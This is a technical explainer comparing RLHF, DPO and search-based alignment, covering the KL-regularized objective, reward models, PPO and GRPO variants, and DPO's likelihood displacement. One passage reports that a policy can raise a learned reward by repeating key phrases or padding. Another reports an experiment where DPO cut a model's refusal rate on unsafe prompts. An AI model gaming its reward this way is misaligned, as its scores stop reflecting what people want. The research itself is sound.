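# RLHF, DPO and search-based alignment compared by prompts, responses, verifier and training cost

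## What do the three approaches have in common, and on what axes do they differ?

Preference alignment is the stage of language model development that shifts a model's answers toward those that people, or some stand-in for people, judge better. Three families of methods do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a scoring model. Search-based alignment leaves the language model unchanged and uses extra computation on each answer, typically by generating several candidates and returning the one with the best score. The three methods have the same mathematical goal, though they have little in common as engineering. In practice, they differ in what each needs to reach that goal.

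### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce a response, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. The alignment literature calls the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions.

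Vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). At that size, the number of possible hundred-token responses has 470 digits. Nobody can list them all, so every practical method works from samples.

Pretraining on a large body of text sets a language model's initial probabilities. It trains the model to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer (on a web forum, it may well be another question). For supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. The model learns to imitate these responses, but it isn't directly taught which of two decent answers is better, because the data contain no comparisons. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned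 model then usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, against which developers measure later drift.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the classic RLHF recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both responses and a human labeler picks one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

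To turn choices into numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one response over the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Developers can also use the formula in reverse to infer rewards from observed choices. They train a network, called a reward model, to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

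The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a reward of 2 means nothing on its own, and rewards for different prompts have no common zero. The formula also makes the strong assumption that a single scale of quality underlies everybody's choices. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects figures from two early RLHF projects, from 2020 and 2022, in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry treats such disagreement as noise, even where it reflects a real difference in taste.

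### The shared objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to train for the highest average reward. Korbak and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. If one response to a prompt scores highest, the policy with the best average reward gives that response every time and nothing else. They call the outcome distribution collapse, and it would follow even from a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. An imperfect reward adds a separate danger, since training can carry the policy into regions where the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. The usual remedy for both is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference model:

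maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

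This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives what is usually called a tilted distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces it to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

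| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 2.79, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 at a distance of 0.32 nats from the reference, so the objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2, but it would be 1.61 nats from the reference, so its objective would be only 0.39, lower than the unchanged model's 0.70.

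The optimum depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5 it puts a probability of 0.80 on C. At β = 5 the three probabilities are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, close to those of the reference model. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

### Three ways to approximate one distribution

The sum takes a second to compute for three responses, but for a real prompt it runs over every possible text, so developers have to approximate the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target distribution from approximating it. A system can fail because its reward misstates what people want, or because the method never gets close to the distribution the reward implies. Better optimization fixes only the second problem and may make the first worse.

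Training a policy to score well on the objective and sampling from nearly the optimal distribution are the same task. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that any policy's shortfall on the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal distribution. In the example, the policy that always answers C falls short by 1.03 − 0.39 = 0.64, and its divergence is also 0.64 nats.

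RLHF moves the model toward that distribution through repeated small changes to its weights, guided by the scores of sampled responses. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the preference pairs. Search samples candidates from the unchanged model and uses scores to choose which one the user sees. In best-of-N, the simplest version, it returns the highest-scoring of N samples.

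The three approaches share a target but can still produce different results. RLHF and DPO yield the same policy when optimization is exact and their classes of policies and rewards match. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states this condition explicitly, and no real training run meets it. For best-of-N, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the result is close to the optimum only in a limit, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that this closeness is not guaranteed in general at a fixed N. With the three responses above, best-of-3 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. This is near the optimum but puts too little probability on A and C and too much on B.

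The approaches have the same target only if the reference model, reward and β are the same. A comparison between an RLHF model trained on one group's labels and a DPO model trained on another group's labels therefore involves two targets as well as two methods.

### The four axes

The three approaches differ in the prompts they need for training. RLHF uses prompts with labeled response pairs to fit the reward model, then prompts without labels to train the policy. Offline DPO uses prompts once, and each must have a labeled response pair. Search needs no training prompts for the policy because it works directly on the user's prompt. However, if search uses a learned scoring model, that model's scores may be less reliable on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

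The second axis is the source of the responses, which may be the current policy, the frozen reference model, another model or people. The source limits what a method can achieve, because a model can learn only from the responses it is trained on, and search can select only among the candidates it draws. Coverage is how much probability a source gives to the good responses.

A verifier must then judge the responses. It may be a person, a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a rule such as a unit test for code. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts verifiers by the form of their output: a ranking, a yes or no, a score, or a written comment. DPO needs only a ranking of two responses, whereas RLHF in its usual form needs a score for each. The approaches also differ in when they need the verifier's output. People can label a fixed dataset in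 advance, but they are too slow and expensive to assess every response sampled during a training run, so that work requires an automatic verifier. Search needs the output before the user gets an answer.

The last axis is training cost, where the approaches differ mainly in when they use compute. RLHF and DPO use extra compute once, to train the policy, and generating each answer then takes as much compute as before. Search avoids training the policy but uses extra compute on every answer. Best-of-16, for example, generates and scores sixteen responses for each one that a user reads. The compute needed for training depends largely on whether the run can use an existing dataset or has to generate and score new responses as it goes.

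### The loss function and the source of the responses

The choice of loss function is separate from the choice of how to collect responses. The loss function determines how a judged response changes the weights, and most losses accept responses from more than one source. Discussions of alignment often merge the two choices by treating DPO as the offline method and reinforcement learning as the online one.

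Online DPO is the clearest counterexample. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes the procedure. At each iteration, the trainer takes a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the current policy. It pairs the responses, and a language model judge labels the better one in each pair. The trainer then updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss against a fixed reference model, and the next iteration samples from the updated policy. The loss is the same as in offline DPO, and only the source of the pairs differs.

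PPO, for years the default reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, normally trains on fresh samples, but *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) describes an offline variant that trains on static data.

Training can also fall between offline and online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and varied s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is offline if the generator never changes and online if it changes after every update. They also ran intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates, which they call semi-online. This design lets them measure the effect of fresh responses while keeping the loss fixed.

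### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

Two pairs of terms, on-policy/off-policy and online/offline, describe where the data come from and when they are collected, but authors do not use them consistently. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by the origin of the responses. Learning is on-policy if the responses come from the current version of the model, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, including human demonstrations, other models and earlier versions of the same model. In the wider reinforcement learning literature, online and offline refer to timing. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps collecting data as it proceeds.

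The online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions usually coincide, but not always. Standard RLHF trains its policy online and on-policy, while DPO on a public preference dataset is offline and off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise in which developers sample a batch of responses from the model they are about to train, label the batch, and only then start DPO. The training is offline because the dataset never changes. The responses are on-policy at the first update, but the policy then moves away from the version that generated them. From then on they are off-policy under the survey's strict definition, although the DPO paper's looser definition also admits data from a recent checkpoint. A run that kept requesting new responses from a larger teacher model would be online and off-policy.

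Other papers define "online" and "offline" differently. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses "online" for data that the model generates and "offline" for demonstrations by people or other models, which is close to what the survey means by on-policy and off-policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* applies the words to how preference labels are collected. In that sense, an RLHF project that gathers human labels once, at the start, is offline, even though its policy trains on fresh samples throughout. A claim that "online beats offline" can therefore mean at least three things, and readers have to check which one an experiment tested.

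The table places four common methods on the axes, with "online" and "offline" referring to the responses on which the policy trains.

| Method | Prompts | Responses | Verifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Labeled pairs for the reward model, then unlabeled prompts for the policy | Fresh samples from the current policy | Reward model fitted to human choices, active during training | Paid in training; online |
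| Offline DPO | Prompts that come with labeled pairs | Fixed set from any source | People or a model, labeling before training starts | Paid in training; offline |
| Online DPO | Unlabeled prompts | Fresh samples from the current policy | Judging language model, reward model or rule, active during training | Paid in training; online |
| Best-of-N | The user's own prompt | N samples from the unchanged model | Reward model or other automatic scorer, active at every answer | No policy training; N generations and N scores per answer |

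## How does RLHF turn preferences into a trained model?

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of RLHF that most later work follows. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, the reward model 33,000 prompts with ranked responses, and the reinforcement learning stage 31,000 prompts with no labels. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

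In the 2026 version of their survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal still call RLHF the dominant alignment method. The reward-model stage has changed little since 2022, but the reinforcement learning algorithm has changed considerably.

### Fitting the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so ranking is much faster than collecting pairs one at a time. Most responses came from supervised models, and some from earlier RLHF models.

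The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The correction also depends on the gap. It is 0.12 per point for the correctly ranked pair and 0.88 for the wrongly ranked one, so training concentrates on the mistakes.

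Each response in a ranking appears in several pairs, so when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also meant that the model had to run on each response only once. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so they finally shifted the scores to make the labelers' demonstrations average zero.

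In a test with five groups of labelers, the reward models that serve as verifiers predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labelers with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with one another about as often, so much higher accuracy was hardly possible. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the same loss and warn that a network trained this way can pick up spurious cues, so a policy may raise its score by repeating key phrases or adding irrelevant padding.

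### The training loop

With the reward model fixed, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample responses from the current policy.
2. Score each complete response with the reward model.
3. Subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
4. Update the policy so that the better responses become more likely, then sample again.

The penalty in step 3 is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives a response a log-probability of −40, while the reference model gives it −55. The penalty is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which reduces a reward-model score of 2.0 to 0.5. On average, this penalty equals the KL term in the shared objective. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at each token but add the reward model's score only at the end of the response.

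In step 4, ordinary calculus can't trace the reward back through the sampled tokens, because each one is a random choice among discrete options. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probability of the responses already sampled. They multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by its advantage, which measures how much better the response was than expected. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

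Raw rewards would also give the right gradient on average, but the estimates are noisy. If two responses score 8 and 9, raw rewards push both up, and which one gains depends on how often each appears in the sample. Subtracting a baseline of 8.5 gives −0.5 and +0.5, so the update pushes the first response down and the second up. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they compute this baseline.

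### PPO: a value network and a clipped update

PPO trains a second network, the value network or critic, which uses the prompt and the response so far to predict the reward still to come. In the simplest setting, if it predicts 1.2 at some point in a response that ends with a reward of 2.0, the next token gets an advantage of +0.8. Other settings blend in the network's later predictions. The value network learns by minimizing the squared error of its predictions. For InstructGPT, it started as a copy of the reward model.

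Generating responses is slow, so it is tempting to take several update steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy uses the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. For each token, PPO maximizes

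min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1. As the token becomes more likely, the objective rises until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so there's no gain from pushing further on this batch. With an advantage of −1, the objective goes flat once ρ falls to 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 1.5 times as likely, the objective is −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, and the gradient that would correct the error survives.

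Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. Without either, the average was −0.39, below zero because training on one task ended far worse than random behavior. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models, but the clipped loss became standard for training those too.

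Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that produced the current batch. Because this limit resets with every new batch, thousands of small clipped steps could still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty discourages this by penalizing divergence from the reference model throughout the run.

Standard PPO-based RLHF holds four models in memory: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. Training updates only the policy and the value network. The reward model scores responses, and the reference model computes their probabilities.

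### GRPO: a group average in place of the value network

The value network takes a lot of memory and compute because it is often about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, since it must make a prediction at every token but the reward usually comes only after the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to eliminate the value network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

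Suppose the policy answers a math question four times and the answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update therefore makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the two wrong answers less likely, including any sound reasoning that came before a mistake.

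The original GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is also 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1. Lanchantin and colleagues leave out this division, as do several newer variants.

*DeepSeekMath* kept PPO's clipped ratio but moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so that the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. The project sampled 64 responses per question and made only one update per batch, so ρ equaled 1 and clipping had no effect. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek was using GRPO for a flagship model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

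The group average is closely related to an older baseline, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. In the example, a correct answer is compared with an average of 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3, and the four advantages are +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group average always gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor.

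If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens often with right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 math problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted. Learned reward models rarely cause this problem because they seldom give two responses exactly the same score. But when the scores are nearly equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation can turn trivial differences into full-sized advantages.

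### Why new prompts need no labels, and why old responses are hard to reuse

Once the reward model is trained, it replaces the labelers, so people only have to supply prompts for the RL loop. If a program can check the answers, the preference data are unnecessary.

Preference labels become less useful as the policy moves away from the models whose responses people judged. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons from the latest policy and repeat the process. *DeepSeekMath* also reports updating its reward model during training, using new samples mixed with 10% of historical data.

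RLHF generates new responses even when large preference datasets already exist, because the policy gradient is an average over what the current policy would write, and a fixed dataset holds what some other source wrote. In principle, one can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the other source. But that weight is a product over tokens, so it can grow exponentially with the response's length. If each of 200 tokens is only 5% more likely under the current policy, the response gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such responses outweigh the rest of the batch.

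PPO avoids the product by using a separate ratio for each token, but this works only while the two policies are close. On data from a very different source, many ratios lie outside the clipping range from the start. A good token whose ratio is above the upper limit gets no gradient, and neither does a bad token whose ratio is below the lower limit. Text written by people did not come from a policy, so there are no original probabilities to use in the ratio. The advantage is also hard to estimate, because two stored responses don't show how well the current policy does on a prompt.

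Lanchantin and colleagues observe that PPO users often allow only a few updates before refreshing the model that generates responses. The theoretical argument for PPO's token ratios relies on an advantage for each token, but GRPO has only one for the whole response, so Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO strictly on fresh samples. DPO's loss doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, which makes it easier to use with a fixed dataset. *Humanline* describes an offline variant that reuses old data with a PPO-style loss, but this requires changes to the algorithm.

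### How much the implementation matters

Two teams can both report using PPO and get very different results, depending on how they implement it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of implementation by adding three techniques one after another to a baseline PPO. For programming tasks, they trained CodeLlama-34B, an open code model, with a reward based on running each program on test cases. They evaluated it on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three difficulty levels, using pass@5, the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves.

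| Training (each PPO row adds to the one above) | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS interview, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | Dialogue, reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
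| + moving-average reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Baseline PPO cut the introductory score to less than half of what the model achieved before reinforcement learning. It wasn't a crude implementation either, since it was based on a public RLHF library and included common PPO refinements. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages to a standard size, so that the size of an update depends less on the scale of the rewards. It brought the score back to roughly its starting level. Larger batches, which average out more of the noise in the gradient, then took PPO past supervised fine-tuning. (The default batch size in the study's other PPO runs was 512.)

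The last technique slowly updates the reference model toward the policy. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold a fast-improving policy too close to its starting point. With a moving reference, the KL penalty no longer measures distance from the original model, so part of the final gain may come from a looser constraint. The paper reports a single figure for each setting, without error bars, so the evidence for the step from 42.3% to 44.4% is weaker than for the recovery from 18.0%.

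The techniques helped less on the dialogue task, where the team trained Llama 2 7B against a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate one. Baseline PPO already did well, and all three techniques together raised its score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

A weak baseline can reverse a paper's conclusion. Xu and colleagues also trained CodeLlama-34B with DPO on its own programs, labeled using the test cases, and it solved 34.2% of the introductory problems. This result beat baseline PPO by 16 points but lost to tuned PPO by 10. The order doesn't change on dialogue, where even baseline PPO scored higher than DPO.

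A claim that a new method beats PPO is therefore only as reliable as the PPO run used for comparison. If that run ended below the supervised model it started from, the comparison mostly shows that PPO training failed. It also helps to check the batch size, how advantages were handled, and how much effort went into tuning each method, since an undertuned DPO baseline would be just as misleading.

An implementation may not match the published formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by the length of the response, which is not part of the PPO objective.

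### Policy-gradient variants in 2025 and 2026

Dividing by length lets the policy reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, each token gets −0.005 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.0005 when it is 1,000 tokens long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In a test on math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy.

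The case against dividing by the standard deviation is less clear. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual objection that the division makes GRPO respond most strongly to prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, which is true of individual advantages but not of the total update. Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt is the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the right and the wrong answers. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

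| Group of eight responses | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Update multiplier, GRPO | Update multiplier, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The evenly split group has the larger multiplier under both rules, but the division narrows the gap by raising the hard prompt's multiplier from 44% to 66% of the even group's. In a simulation with 6,000 simplified prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest ones where Dr. GRPO stalled. The division therefore looks more like a choice about which prompts to favor than an error.

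Other variants change the clipping. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate and the clipped loss are separate design choices, so developers can combine them freely. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2% before its gradient vanishes, which makes it hard for rare but useful choices to become more likely. DAPO also drops the KL term and, as *AEM* (2026) describes, discards groups with identical rewards, averages the loss over tokens and adjusts the reward for overlong responses.

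GSPO computes and clips one ratio for the whole response, matching the scope of the reward. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as particularly suited to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The same survey covers SAPO, which comes from the developers of the Qwen models and replaces clipping's hard cutoff with a gradual one. CISPO, which *APPO* (2026) traces to the MiniMax-M1 project, limits the weight on each token but never cuts off its gradient entirely.

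Many of these variants came from work on reasoning, where a rule checks the answer. This is also why they often omit the KL term. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, while a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. The argument doesn't apply to RLHF with a learned reward model.

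No variant is clearly best so far. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) calls the variants largely heuristic. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) ran three of them on the same 8-billion-parameter model. On HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, DAPO scored 45.2, GSPO 44.3 and CISPO 42.4. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed GRPO's normalization one piece at a time in a 1-billion-parameter model learning grade-school math. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, so its average lead was smaller than the difference between its own runs. The prompt format mattered far more. GRPO more than doubled the model's accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely improved it when the prompt contained only the question.

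## How does DPO learn from preferences without a reward model?

RLHF first fits a reward model to preferences, then trains a policy to optimize that reward. The formula that gives the optimal policy for a reward can be inverted to give the reward for which a policy would be optimal, using only that policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used this to write the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO can therefore replace both stages of RLHF with a single round of training on preference pairs.

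### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the tilted distribution, with its normalizing term written out:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C it was 2.79, but nobody can compute it for a real prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

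r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, β is 1, the first term is 0.97 for C and −0.03 for B, and log Z(x) is 1.03. Adding log Z(x) to each first term gives 2 for C and 1 for B, the rewards the example started from.

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels, and 0.97 − (−0.03) gives the correct difference of 1 without it. The last step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss and replace the unknown π* with the policy in training. For one preference pair, the DPO loss is

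−log σ(β · h(chosen) − β · h(rejected)), where h(y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The quantity β · h(y) is the implicit reward. To compute the loss, the trainer only needs to run the policy and the reference model on two stored responses. Offline DPO samples no responses during training and uses no value network.

Writing the reward this way does not, in principle, restrict which reward functions DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can take the form β · h(y) once a suitable constant is added for each prompt. These constants change neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. DPO still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption that one scale of quality explains all choices.

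### What each update does

A DPO step moves the policy's weights in the direction

β · σ(β · h(rejected) − β · h(chosen)) · [∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x)]

The bracketed term in the DPO gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(...) scales this update. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy equals the reference model, then falls to 0.35 if the chosen response's implicit reward is 0.6 higher than the rejected one's and rises to 0.65 if it is 0.6 lower. Training therefore concentrates on wrongly ranked pairs, as it does for a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

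The weight on a preference pair's update shrinks as the gap between its two log-ratios grows, but it never reaches zero. It falls to 0.007 at a gap of 50 nats when β = 0.1, and at a gap of 10 nats when β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the policy drift much further from the reference model before the updates fade.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. With β = 0.1, two very different outcomes can score the same:

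| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Chosen response's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 7.4 times the old one |
| −3 | −9 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.05 times the old one |

Both outcomes improve on the starting loss of 0.69, but in the second, the preferred response has become 20 times less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, other responses must have become more likely, and the loss contains no term for them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a common form of this, in which the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about.

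In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where the chosen responses become less probable on average even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more probable are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even in a very simple setting. In one experiment, three models were trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The models had to say whether they agreed with a statement in the prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. This was harmless because variants with the same meaning, such as a lowercase "yes", became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from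 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and an internal state that summarizes the text so far. A DPO step moves that state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, if the hypothetical vectors were (2, 0) for the chosen token No, (3, 1) for the rejected token Never and (−2, 0) for Yes, the step would be along (−1, −1). It would change the scores by −2 for No, −4 for Never and +2 for Yes. No gains relative to Never, as the loss requires, but the subtraction cancels what the two words share, and Yes gains the most.

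The same thing can happen with full-length responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated pairs of answers to unsafe prompts and was then trained on them with DPO, with refusals marked as better. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. The model already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and training on them moved probability from refusing to complying.

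This is a serious failure, but it comes from an unusual dataset. DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement there is often benign. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further in *AlphaPO* and argue that a controlled amount of displacement helps, because slightly lower probabilities for the training responses can make outputs more diverse. A falling chosen log-probability therefore doesn't by itself show that training went wrong, but it is a reason to check what the model now writes.

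### Proposed repairs

A common fix is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, derive a similar likelihood term from the pessimistic principle of lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data contain no information about.

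Changing the data can work better. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the model's internal states are for the two responses in a pair. Training on high-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, didn't predict these changes. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. When more than about 15% of pairs were kept, the old problem returned.

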